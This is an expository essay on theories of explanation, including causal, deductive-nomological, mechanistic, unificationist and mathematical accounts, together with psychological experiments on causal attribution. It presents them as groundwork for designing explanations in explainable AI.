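# Explanation as causal reasoning and inference to the best explanation: philosophy, psychology and the design of AI explanations

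## The argument and the terms it uses

An explanation is, roughly, an answer to a question about why or how something happened. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a good answer, and psychologists have more recently run experiments on the answers people give and accept. Researchers in both fields widely hold that to explain an event is to say what caused it, and that people settle on a cause by asking which hypothesis would best explain what they observe. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users, have adopted this view as a guide to design.

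Suppose Nora is due at a restaurant at seven and arrives at twenty to eight. Her friend Sam asks why she is late, and she answers that the rail company cancelled her train. Nora's late arrival is the *explanandum*, the fact or event that an explanation is about. The cancellation is one of its many causes. A signal had also failed at the junction, the station had no free taxi, Nora sold her car in the spring, the restaurant is six miles from her office, and Sam had proposed seven o'clock rather than eight. If any one of these had been different, she would probably have been on time. The whole set of factors that produced an event is its *complete explanation*. The one or two factors that someone offers as "the" explanation are the *selected explanation*.

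The psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, illustrates the difference with a man who orders carrot cake when he could have had chocolate cake. "Carrot cake is his favourite" is usually a good enough answer. But it rests on unstated background, such as the fact that people tend to order what they like, and on a deeper causal structure that one could in principle trace back to the big bang. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), similarly describes a "whole explanation", the whole truth about how an event came about, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know that much. In his example of a car crash, one person blames the bald tyre, another the driver's drunkenness, and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless. On Lewis's account, these three people may agree about what caused the crash but disagree about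 which part of its history matters most for the inquiry at hand.

"Explanation" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean a *product*, such as the sentence that Nora speaks, or a *process*, the mental work of finding out why something happened. Lombrozo points out that the process can go on without ever yielding a product. A mechanic who spends an afternoon failing to work out why an engine stalls has still been engaged in explaining. Lombrozo divides the process into two steps, inferring the complete explanation and then selecting from it. A person's "complete" explanation may have many gaps, since Nora, for example, doesn't know how railway signals work. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) adds a social process, in which one person passes knowledge of the causes to another, usually in conversation.

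### The argument

The view that researchers on explainable AI have adopted has three premises.

1. To explain an event is to give information about its causes.
2. People, scientists among them, accept a causal hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do.
3. Ordinary people reason in this way, with preferences among explanations that experiments can measure.

The conclusion is that an artificial system explains well when it gives the causes of its output, selected to fit the user's question, in a form that lets the user weigh hypotheses.

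The first premise concerns explanation as a product. It comes from Lewis, who holds that whoever explains an event gives "some information about its causal history". Because "some" information is enough, an explanation can name a cause, trace a chain of causes, or describe in general terms the kind of process that was at work. It can also rule something out. Lewis imagines someone asking why a CIA man was present when a statesman dropped dead, and being told that it was just coincidence. The reply names no cause, but the questioner learns from it that no plot figures in the recent history of the event.

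The second premise is about the process. At twenty past seven, Sam is alone at the table and has several hypotheses about why Nora isn't there: she has forgotten, she is stuck at work, or her train is not running. Sam's phone shows an alert about a signal fault on Nora's line, and Sam settles on the train as the explanation. Philosophers call this pattern *inference to the best explanation*. Gilbert Harman introduced the term in 1965 for an idea close to the "abduction" of the earlier American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

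This kind of inference and explanation connect the same facts in opposite directions, so they are easy to confuse. In an example from *Argument and Explanation* (Hahn and Tešić, 2023), someone walks into the kitchen, sees tooth marks in the cheese and concludes that there was a mouse. The mouse explains the tooth marks, which are evidence that there was a mouse. The person doesn't need an argument that something nibbled the cheese, because they can see the marks.

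Premise 3 is a claim for psychologists to test. Lombrozo lists several features that make people rate an explanation more highly: simplicity, breadth, consistency with what they already know, and coherence. Some of these also make people think the explanation is more probable. *Causal Explanation*, a handbook chapter by Lombrozo and Vasilyeva with the same title as Lewis's essay, describes an experiment that found the kind of measurable preference the premise refers to. Participants diagnosed a patient whose two symptoms could be explained either by a single disease that caused both or by two diseases that caused one each. A substantial share chose the single disease even when the frequencies of the diseases made the pair more likely.

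None of the three premises is about machines, so the conclusion depends on a further assumption that people asking why want roughly the same thing from a machine as from another person. Miller treats human explanation as a good place to start, and takes a reason from the researchers Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who argue that because people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they already use for human behaviour.

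A recurring example in Miller's survey illustrates what the conclusion requires. An imaginary program sorts pictures of arthropods by features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. It labels one picture "spider", and the user asks why it chose spider instead of beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. This reply cites something that led to the label, and it fits the question because leg number separates spiders from beetles. Citing the animal's lack of a stinger would not have helped, because beetles have no stinger in the program's model either. The user then asks how the program arrived at eight, and it highlights the legs it counted. This lets the user check a rival hypothesis, for instance that the program counted a pair of feelers as legs.

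### Where the argument comes from

The parts of the argument are old, but their combination is fairly recent and owes most to Lombrozo. Lombrozo's review *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) already held that explanations typically cite causes. Someone who explains a forest fire by lightning picks out one cause, takes for granted that lightning can start fires, and leaves out both the oxygen, which was needed, and the thunder, which was not. Lombrozo's 2012 chapter brought together philosophers' causal theories of explanation, the literature on inference to the best explanation, and experiments on which explanations people prefer. The chapter is more cautious than premise 1, because Lombrozo counts mathematical explanations as non-causal and declines to treat explanation as simply a kind of causal reasoning.

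The psychologists Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller brought this material to engineers in "Explaining Explanation", a series of essays that began in 2017 in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. *Explaining explanation, part 2* (Hoffman, Mueller and Klein, 2017) surveyed experiments on the many forms of causal reasoning, to give people who build systems that explain more options to choose from. *Explaining Explanation, Part 4* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2018) discussed deep neural networks and proposed that users work out explanations for themselves by trying to fool the network and watching where it fails.

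Many of the same researchers wrote *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long literature review for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The review comes close to stating the combined view. It describes explanation, as a cognitive process, as closely related to both causal reasoning, "perhaps even the same", and inference to the best explanation. Its table of key papers credits Lombrozo with the thesis that explanation involves both causal reasoning and abduction. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) conclude that building a machine that reasons abductively and building one that explains are closely linked problems, because writers so often define abduction as inferring the best explanation.

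Miller addressed AI researchers directly in a survey that appeared as a preprint in 2018 and a journal article in 2019. Miller objected that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the matter for decades. Miller drew four findings from more than 250 publications: people ask contrastive questions, select among causes, care more about causes than probabilities, and explain in conversation. The philosophical part opens with a quotation from Lewis. Miller's loose definition of explainable AI, in which an agent reveals the underlying causes of its own or another agent's decisions, applies premise 1 to machines.

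### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Everything so far depends on what "cause" means. The usual way to make this exact is a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on its direct causes. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the standard definition: variables whose values come from outside the model, variables whose values the model determines, one equation for each variable the model determines, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. A *causal graph* is a picture of such a model, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the second's equation.

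For Nora's evening the graph could look like this:

signal fault → cancellation → late arrival ← no free taxi

Another arrow runs from the cancellation to the departure board at the station. Every variable is either yes or no. The company cancels the train exactly when the signal fails, and the board shows "cancelled" exactly when the company cancels the train. Nora is late exactly when the train is cancelled and no taxi is free. Factors outside the model determine whether the signal fails and whether a taxi is free, and the probability distribution specifies how often each happens. Harding and colleagues use an example with much the same structure, in which Alice comes home with a tan if she was in Rome and the sun was out there, or if she went to a tanning salon.

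An *intervention* is a change made to one variable from outside, so that any resulting change in another variable must come through the first. In the model, this means replacing the variable's own equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation as it was. For example, anyone who sees "cancelled" on the departure board has good reason to expect Nora to be late. But if a prankster switches the board to "cancelled" on an evening when the trains are running, the board no longer depends on the cancellation, and Nora arrives on time because no arrow leads from the board to her arrival. A table of how often messages and late arrivals occur together would not show this difference between seeing the message and producing it. If a controller instead intervenes on the cancellation, by finding a way to run the train despite the failed signal, Nora's arrival does change. In the model, therefore,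 the cancellation is a cause of her lateness and the message is not.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as "If the train had run, Nora would have been on time". To check this claim, we start from the evening as it was, with the signal out of order and no taxi free. We set the cancellation to "no", keep the signal and the taxis as they were, and work through the equations again. Nora arrives at seven, so the claim is true in this model. "If a taxi had been free, she would have been on time" is also true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* covers a family of theories that analyse causation itself in terms of counterfactuals. In the simplest version, "one event caused another" means that the second would not have occurred without the first.

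Miller uses these distinctions to sort the questions people ask an explainer. Answering a *what* question requires only inference from things that tend to go together, as when a passenger reads the board and infers that Nora will be late. Answering a *how* question requires interventions, because the explainer has to find the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. Miller considers *why* questions the hardest, because the explainer has to mentally undo events that occurred and simulate others that did not.

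### Bayes' rule

Sam, waiting at the table, does not know which causes were at work and has to judge how probable each hypothesis is. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in. Let P(H) be the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) the probability of the evidence overall. The probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is then

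P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

A set-up that Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe, from an experiment by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach, provides easy numbers. A coin flip selects one of two urns. The first holds 30 black balls and 10 white, the second 15 black and 25 white. Somebody draws one ball from the selected urn, and it is black. The probability that it came from the first urn is

(3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/2) = 2/3.

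One black ball has moved the first urn from 1/2 to 2/3, because that urn yields black balls twice as often as the other.

Sam's problem has the same form with less precise numbers. "Nora forgot" and "the train isn't running and there are no taxis" predict an empty chair at twenty past seven about equally well, so the empty chair doesn't help Sam choose between them. More useful are how often Nora forgets things, which goes into P(H), and the alert on Sam's phone, which is much more probable if the trains have stopped than if Nora forgot. The rule has no separate term for how simple or satisfying a hypothesis is. But Lombrozo and Vasilyeva report that most advocates of inference to the best explanation regard it as a distinct kind of inference, in which such qualities help guide the judgement.

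## Explaining as giving causes

For about two decades after 1948, the leading philosophical theory of explanation made no reference to causes. Much of the case for premise 1, that to explain an event is to give information about its causes, comes from how that theory failed.

### The deductive-nomological model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with facts about the particular case. The name "deductive-nomological" comes from *nomos*, the Greek word for law. An explanation of this kind has the form

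C₁, C₂, … Cₖ (particular conditions)

L₁, L₂, … Lᵣ (general laws)

therefore E (the explanandum).

The deduction must be valid and must require at least one of the laws. The premises must be true and testable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives a simple example. An infant's cells have three copies of chromosome 21, and any infant whose cells have three copies has Down's syndrome, so this infant has Down's syndrome.

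Hempel belonged to the logical positivists, who distrusted any claim that went beyond possible experience, including claims about causation. The model needs only logic and laws. For Hempel, to explain something is to show that we should have expected it. The model therefore makes explanation and prediction nearly the same, since anyone who had the premises in advance could have predicted the event.

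Many laws are only statistical, so Hempel later added a second kind of explanation, in which the premises make the event highly probable. For example, we can explain a man's brain damage by saying that his brain went without oxygen for five minutes and that almost everyone to whom this happens suffers brain damage. But this account leaves improbable events unexplained. Doctors explain lung cancers by smoking, even though smoking two packs a day for forty years doesn't make lung cancer probable. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, calls it untenable to keep only the deductive kind of explanation, since physics gives strong signs that the universe is not deterministic.

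### The flagpole, the barometer and the pills

Other counterexamples did more damage, because they satisfy every one of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions and still explain nothing. In the best known, a flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so

shadow = height / tan(elevation of the sun) = 10 m / tan 45° = 10 m.

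This is a good explanation of the shadow's length. But we can turn the equation round:

height = shadow × tan(elevation of the sun) = 10 m × tan 45° = 10 m.

Deducing the pole's height from the length of its shadow uses true premises and the same law, and is just as valid as deducing the shadow's length from the height. On the deductive-nomological model, the shadow therefore explains the height of the pole. Hardly anyone accepts this, since the pole is 10 metres high because somebody cut it to that length. The sun's elevation can also be deduced from the pole's height and the shadow's length, though neither affects the sun.

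Interventions show the difference. If someone saws 4 metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 6 metres. If they instead shorten the shadow to 6 metres by shining a strong lamp on its last 4 metres, the pole is still 10 metres high, although the second equation gives a height of 6. As long as nobody interferes, we can use the law to calculate either length from the other, but the shadow's length depends on the pole's height and not the other way round.

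The barometer example has a slightly different structure. Whenever a barometer falls rapidly, a storm is approaching; this barometer is falling rapidly; therefore a storm is approaching. This argument works as a forecast but not as an explanation, because a drop in air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, and pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring rain. The departure board at Nora's station was the same kind of case.

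Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man named Butch who takes birth control pills. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so Butch does not become pregnant. The premises do mention something that can prevent pregnancy, but not in Butch, who would not become pregnant even if he stopped taking the pills.

Hempel replied that such cases raise only practical questions. He accepted that the model allows some useless arguments, but held that philosophers have no business deciding what is useful. The Internet Encyclopedia calls this reply cogent but adds that virtually every later attempt to improve on the theory has treated the objections as sound. Bas van Fraassen is one of the few who took Hempel's side on this point. He imagined a tower whose owner chose its height so that its shadow would reach a particular terrace, and concluded that in the right context a tower's shadow can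 explain its height. A defender of causal explanation can answer that the owner's plan explains the height, because the plan helped to cause the tower and the shadow came afterwards.

*Unification* theories are another attempt to account for explanation without causes. On these theories, an explanation brings an event under a pattern that covers many others. A virus explains a patient's disease because the case falls under "this virus leads to this disease", which falls under a broader pattern of viruses leading to diseases. Lombrozo notes that defenders of this view have to specify which patterns count as explanatory. The flagpole problem shows why, since "poles with 10-metre shadows at this hour are 10 metres high" is a general pattern but doesn't explain a pole's height.

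### Processes and histories

Salmon first tried to repair Hempel's model with statistics, treating an explanation as a list of the factors that affect an event's probability. He gave this up because he came to think that predictive knowledge, however complete, is not enough for understanding. A being that knew all the laws and the exact starting state of the universe could predict everything, but Salmon thought it would still not understand why things happen, because it could not tell a causal process from a *pseudo-process*.

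Salmon's example of a pseudo-process is the bright spot that a rotating searchlight casts on the clouds. The spot moves across the clouds, but its position at one moment doesn't produce its position at the next. The rotating lamp produces both. One of his tests is whether a process can carry a mark. If someone puts a red filter over the lamp, the light stays red all the way to the cloud, but if the spot is reddened at one place on the cloud, it turns white again as soon as it moves on.

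On this account, to explain an event is to trace the continuous processes that led to it and the points where they interacted, and an explanation gets better as it approaches the fundamental physical mechanisms. This fits billiard balls better than Nora's evening, because a train that never ran and a taxi that wasn't there can't carry marks to anything. People seem to treat absences as a special case. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (Vasil and Lombrozo, 2022) describes a study by Jonathan Livengood and Edouard Machery that used stories about things that failed to happen, such as a rope not breaking. Participants were more willing to agree that the outcome happened *because* the rope did not break than that the rope's not breaking *caused* it.

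Lewis can accommodate absences more easily, since on his account causation rests on counterfactuals such as "if the train had run, Nora would have been on time." On his view, the shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height because it plays no part in the pole's causal history. Lewis can also say why so many deductive-nomological arguments looked like explanations. Their premises often describe part of the event's causal history, and when they don't, as with the barometer, the arguments explain nothing.

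Lewis doesn't rank explanations on a single scale. An explanation can be bad because it is false, gives too little information, or repeats what the questioner already knows. On this tolerant view, though, nearly everything in an event's past counts as explanatory. Nora's birth is in the causal history of her late arrival, so "she was born in 1991" would give some information about that history. Lewis can reply that Sam wanted to know something else, but then his account depends mostly on a theory of how people select causes, which premise 1 doesn't supply.

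### Woodward's interventions

James Woodward builds a stricter standard into the theory itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents his account, "C causes E" is true if and only if there is a possible intervention on C that would change E, or would change how probable the various values of E are. An explanation of why E has the value it does then needs

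1. a true generalisation E = f(C), which holds under at least some interventions on C;
2. the actual value of C, from which the value of E follows.

Together these must also tell us how E would have differed if C had been different. Woodward calls questions of this form *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*.

The first two items look much like Hempel's model, but the requirement about changes is new. We can use the height of the pole and the elevation of the sun to work out how long the shadow would have been if either had been different. With the sun at 30 degrees, for instance, it would have been 17.3 metres long. The shadow and Butch's pills fail this requirement, because changing the shadow would not have changed the pole's height, and Butch would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

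The generalisation needn't be a law of nature. Hooke's law, F = −kx, gives the force with which a spring pulls back when stretched by a distance x. It holds only until the spring overstretches, but within that range it correctly describes what interventions on x would do, which is enough for Woodward. This matters outside physics, where universal laws are scarce and nobody knows one that links, for example, rail cancellations to dinner.

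A better explanation, for Woodward, answers more of these questions about the same explanandum. Galileo's law for a falling body, v = gt with g = 9.8 m/s², gives a stone a speed of 19.6 m/s after two seconds. Newton's theory gives the same speed but derives g from the mass of the Earth, M, and the distance from its centre, r:

g = GM / r².

From this we can work out that a stone dropped from twice as far out would accelerate a quarter as much, and so reach about 4.9 m/s after two seconds. Galileo's law doesn't cover that case. But breadth alone doesn't help. If we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law about gases, the combination covers more systems than either law does, but we learn nothing more from it about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

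Some philosophers complain that Woodward never says what makes his counterfactuals true. He answers that ordinary science can do this. Newtonian gravity explains why a bottle would fall if someone let go of it, and no metaphysical explanation is needed as well. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object instead that Woodward's standard seems to favor the most detailed explanation every time. An explanation in terms of atoms will always answer more what-if questions than one in terms of stones and windows, so it should always count as better, but neither scientists nor anyone else always prefers it.

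### Strevens's pruning

Michael Strevens starts with a full physical description of the causes and then removes most of it. Suppose a stone breaks a window. The description would include the stone's exact mass, speed, path and colour, the air currents and the gravitational pull of the neighbour's car. Together with the laws of physics, these facts entail that the window breaks and exactly how. But the explanandum is only that it breaks, so Strevens asks of each premise whether the conclusion still follows without it. It still follows without the stone's colour or the car's gravitational pull, so he removes both. He can't entirely remove the premise that the stone weighed 412 grams and was moving at 11 metres per second, but he can replace it with a weaker one, such as that the stone struck hard enough to exceed the strength of the glass. When any further weakening would break the deduction,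 the remaining factors are the ones that made a difference.

The same procedure shows why Butch's pills are irrelevant. We can delete them, reduce the law to "no man becomes pregnant", and still deduce that Butch does not become pregnant. Strevens gets the direction of explanation from the physical influences he starts with. A deduction explains an effect only if it mirrors how the causes led to it, and deducing a pole's height from its shadow does not meet this condition.

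Without a limit, the pruning would go too far, because "Either a stone or a sonic boom struck the window hard enough" is weaker still and also entails that the window broke. Strevens therefore requires that the processes covered by one explanation be very similar in terms of fundamental physics. Critics find this requirement vague. Angela Potochnik also objects that it conflicts with scientific practice. Ecologists seem content to explain the rise and fall of predators and prey of all kinds with one pair of equations, the Lotka-Volterra equations, though lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies have little in common physically. Strevens accepts such explanations when they take the physical details for granted as background, but does not regard them as very deep on their own.

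### Mechanisms and the dispute over detail

Many biologists explain things by describing how they work. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver built a theory of explanation on this practice in 2000. They define a *mechanism* as parts and activities organised so that together they produce an effect, and they hold that explaining the effect means describing the mechanism. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery by Woodward's definition of a cause. Mechanists think the explanation is incomplete until it also describes what the drug does in the body.

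Mechanists differ about what causation is. Machamer, Darden and Craver doubt that any general theory of it would be illuminating, and prefer to speak of particular activities such as pushing and attracting. Stuart Glennan holds that one thing causes another when a mechanism connects them, whereas the usual approach explains mechanisms in terms of causes. Craver's later work draws on Woodward's account of causation. Mechanists agree more about what makes an explanation better, and most think that more relevant detail improves it.

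The test case has been the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the *action potential*, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the currents that flow through the cell's membrane during a pulse. For potassium the equation is

current = g × n⁴ × (V − E).

Here g is the greatest conductance the membrane can have for potassium, V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which there would be no net flow of potassium. n lies between 0 and 1 and varies with voltage and time. With a similar equation for sodium and a small term for leakage, the model reproduces the shape of the pulse. It also predicts how the pulse would change if an experimenter altered the potassium concentration outside the cell, because that changes E. But Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted their recordings. They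 did not know what opened and closed in the membrane, and biologists found only later that the potassium channel has four subunits.

Craver concludes that the model was a "mechanism sketch", which falls short of a full explanation. Critics such as Arnon Levy, Mazviita Chirimuuta and Lauren Ross reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. There is a similar debate about smoking. Elliott Sober suggests that the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does, because they produce the cancer, and that extra detail at worst "explains too much". Ross's work on diseases with many underlying causes suggests a problem with this view, because any one carcinogen makes a difference to only some cases, while smoking makes a difference to most and is what doctors try to prevent.

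Mechanists can't require every detail that makes any difference, because then an explanation of a nerve pulse would have to include quantum mechanics. Craver and David Kaplan accepted this in 2020 and tried to say where a mechanistic explanation may stop. The line is hard to draw in general. Mechanists typically say that molecules in motion explain the behaviour of a gas better than temperature and pressure do, yet they don't ask for the exact forces between the molecules, which also make some difference.

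Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what is being explained. The four subunits add nothing to an explanation of why the pulse has the shape it does, given how the membrane's conductances change with voltage, but they are part of the explanation of why the conductances change that way. Woodward makes the related point that once we know the values of certain coarse variables, the finer ones may make little or no further difference to the outcome. More detail therefore helps when it would change the answer to the question being asked. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face the same choice of level.

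### Whether people ask for mechanisms

Philosophers meant most of these theories as accounts of good explanation in science. In 2012 Lombrozo knew of no experiment that had compared them on cases where their predictions differ. But psychologists had studied whether people who want to explain an event look for a statistical pattern or for a mechanism, which is a closely related question.

Harold Kelley gave the statistical answer in 1967. Take the event "Kim had a traffic accident last night". On Kelley's model a person looks for the factor that is present when accidents happen and absent when they don't, much as a statistician would. If other drivers had no accidents last night and Kim has often had them on other nights, the cause is something about Kim. Cheng and Novick (1992) define this *covariation* as the change in the probability of the effect between cases with the candidate cause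 and cases without it:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause).

If Kim has an accident on 3 trips in 100 and other drivers on 1 in 100, ΔP, the difference between the two rates, is 0.02. Cheng and Novick report that researchers generally regard covariation as necessary but not sufficient for inferring a cause. A falling barometer, for example, covaries with storms but doesn't cause them.

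Ahn, Kalish, Medin and Gelman (1995), in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, tested whether people look for covariation at all. In three of their four experiments, participants read short descriptions of events, such as "John had an accident on Route 7 yesterday", and indicated what they would need to know to explain them. On Kelley's model, people should ask whether others had accidents there too, or whether John has them often. Participants usually asked about possible mechanisms instead, such as whether John was drunk or the car had a mechanical fault. They also described mechanisms when they proposed causes of their own.

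Drunkenness covaries with accidents, so a question about drink might really be a question about covariation. The fourth experiment addressed this possibility. As *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes it, one group of participants read statements such as "John does not know how to drive" and rated how strong a covariation each implied. A second group received either one of these statements or a statistical one of matching strength, for instance that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. The second group was much more inclined to blame the accident on John when given the statement that described a mechanism.

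*Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction* (Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon, 1994) measured the preference in a smaller study. It divided 62 students between two tasks, one of which was to rate, on a seven-point scale, how probable it was that an explanation was at least part of the true one. Explanations that gave a mechanism, like "Kim is near-sighted and tends not to wear her glasses while driving", averaged 4.80. Statistical ones, like "Kim is much more likely to have traffic accidents than other people are", averaged 3.34. Adding a second mechanism, such as a slick road, raised the rating to 5.22, though two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Adding a second statistical explanation left the rating at 3.33. The researchers think people combine mechanisms into a story and judge how plausible the story is. Bad eyesight and a slick road fit into one story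 more easily than two statistics do.

These experiments used familiar events, though. People already know how drinking leads to accidents, and they may have learned it from covariation. So the results show what people look for when they use existing knowledge to explain a particular event, but much less about how they discover causes.

Vasil and Lombrozo avoided this by pairing things that people don't usually connect, such as raising twins and noticing an approaching tsunami early. In one experiment, 251 participants saw a table of data for each pair, showing either no covariation or very strong covariation. For some pairs, they also read a possible mechanism, such as parents of twins getting practice in spotting small differences. Some participants then rated how strong the causal relationship was, while others rated how good the explanation was, both on a nine-point scale.

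Covariation raised the causal ratings (from 2.59 to 7.46) more than the explanation ratings (from 2.76 to 5.74). The mechanism raised the explanation ratings more, by about 1.0 point compared with 0.4 for the causal ratings. The difference for mechanisms was not significant in the first experiment, which had trained participants to read data tables, but it appeared again in two later experiments.

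Covariation thus improved explanations here more than the mechanism did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore covariation. But the comparison isn't quite fair to mechanisms, since participants had near-perfect covariation data and a rather far-fetched mechanism. The difference between the two kinds of rating is more informative. If "E happened because of C" meant no more to people than "C caused E", the same information should have affected both ratings in the same way. People seem to also want an explanation to tell them how the cause led to the effect. That is still information about causes, so it fits premise 1 as Lewis states it, but people may find an explanation that only names a cause unsatisfying.

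## Explanations by purpose, reason, kind and mathematics

Some good explanations don't seem to name a cause. People explain things by pointing to a mathematical fact, what something is for, someone's reason for acting, or what kind of thing something is. If premise 1 is right, these explanations must still be about causes.

### Pegs, bridges and strawberries

In an example that Hilary Putnam published in 1975, a board has a round hole one inch across, and a rigid peg has a square end 15/16 of an inch wide. The peg won't go through, because its diagonal is

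15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches.

Putnam points out that we could in principle deduce the same result from the positions and velocities of all the particles in the board and the peg. He thinks this would be a terrible explanation, if it were one at all, because it would obscure the two facts that matter, the shapes and the rigidity.

The peg example poses little threat to premise 1, though. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, counts it as an ordinary causal explanation. We learn from the peg's squareness that it has some properties that will make it jam against the rim, but not which ones. Lewis's account allows for causal information this general.

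The bridges of Königsberg are a harder case. In the eighteenth century, seven bridges connected four pieces of land in the town. Five bridges led to one piece and three to each of the others. Nobody managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk, and Leonhard Euler showed why. Each time a walker passes through a piece of land, she uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. A piece of land with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends. A walk has one start and one end, so at most two pieces of land can have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did.

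In Lange's simplest example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3.

Lange accepts that this explanation mentions causes. The mother would have succeeded if someone had handed her one more strawberry, so on Woodward's account the number of strawberries is a cause of her failure. But Lange denies that the number explains the failure by being a cause of it. She would have failed however she moved her hands and whatever the laws of nature had been. In his view, the arithmetic limits what any causes could do and shows that her failure was more strongly necessary than laws about particular forces could make it.

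His most elaborate example is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the weight at the end of another and both swing in the same plane. It has at least four positions in which it would stay at rest if somebody placed it there carefully. We can find them by calculating the forces, but there is another way. Two angles fix the pendulum's position, and each angle comes back to where it started after a full turn, so the possible positions together form a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. The rest positions are the points on this surface where the potential energy has a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. A theorem about surfaces of this shape says that

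minima − saddles + maxima = 0.

There must be at least one minimum and one maximum, so there are at least two saddles, and therefore at least four rest positions. This argument doesn't depend on the weights or on gravity, so Lange also applies it to a double pendulum moved by springs. He thinks only the mathematical explanation can explain why two such different pendulums *both* have at least four rest positions, because two separate calculations of forces would make the similarity look like a coincidence.

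Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, reply that some double pendulums have fewer than four rest positions. The theorem holds only if the potential energy is mathematically well behaved, which depends on the forces. They argue that Lange gets purely mathematical explanations by moving the causal facts out of the answer and into the question. For example, bees build hexagonal cells because evolution favoured bees that saved wax, and because hexagons divide a plane into equal areas with the least total boundary. Lange agrees that this explanation is causal. But if we ask why bees *that use as little wax as possible* build hexagons, only the geometry is left as an answer. In the same way, if we ask why a flagpole's shadow is 10 metres long, given that the pole is 10 metres high, the sun is at 45 degrees and light travels in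 straight lines, only trigonometry is left. Lange more or less accepts that this answer would be distinctively mathematical.

This is a good objection to the bee and pendulum examples. It seems weaker against the strawberry example, since anyone who asks why the mother failed will normally already have the numbers in mind.

Another reply grants that the strawberry explanation isn't causal, but holds that it works the same way causal explanations do. Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, point out that it tells us what the mother's failure depended on. With 21 or 24 strawberries, she could have succeeded. To test whether this information is what explains her failure, they suppose we knew only that sharing 23 strawberries evenly among three children is mathematically impossible, and had no idea whether any other number would have worked. It is doubtful that we would then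 have an explanation. If we also learn that 24 would have worked, we may have a thin one. Her failure is equally independent of the laws of nature in both cases, so this independence can't be what makes the difference.

Craver and Povich, in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object to Lange that these explanations also have a direction. If a mother of three shared her strawberries equally, we can deduce that she didn't have 23, but her success doesn't explain how many she had. This is the flagpole problem again, and a what-if test solves it in the same way. Changing the number of strawberries can change whether she can share them equally, but changing how she shares them doesn't change the number she started with.

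Strevens tries to explain the bridges case in fully causal terms. He thinks the mathematics only represents how the layout of the town constrains the causal process of walking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard to extend to the strawberries, where no physical structure seems to be the obstacle. Woodward is more open to non-causal explanation. *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (Woodward, 2018) considers keeping the requirement that an explanation answer what-if questions while letting the answers rest on mathematics, or on changes that no intervention could bring about. For instance, some physicists explain the stability of planetary orbits by space having three dimensions, since stable orbits would be impossible with more. Nobody can intervene on the number of dimensions, but we can still work out what would happen if it were different.

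### Unification as a rival

Lange's point about the two pendulums resembles the idea behind unification theories, that an explanation helps us understand by covering many cases at once. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From this, physicists can derive two facts about gases that were previously separate, Boyle's law and the rates at which gases diffuse.

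Friedman needed a way to count independent facts, and Philip Kitcher showed that Friedman's method didn't work. Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead. A pattern is a derivation with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling them in. The best system of arguments derives as many of our beliefs as possible from as few patterns as possible, with strict instructions for filling in the blanks. An argument explains something if it belongs to that system.

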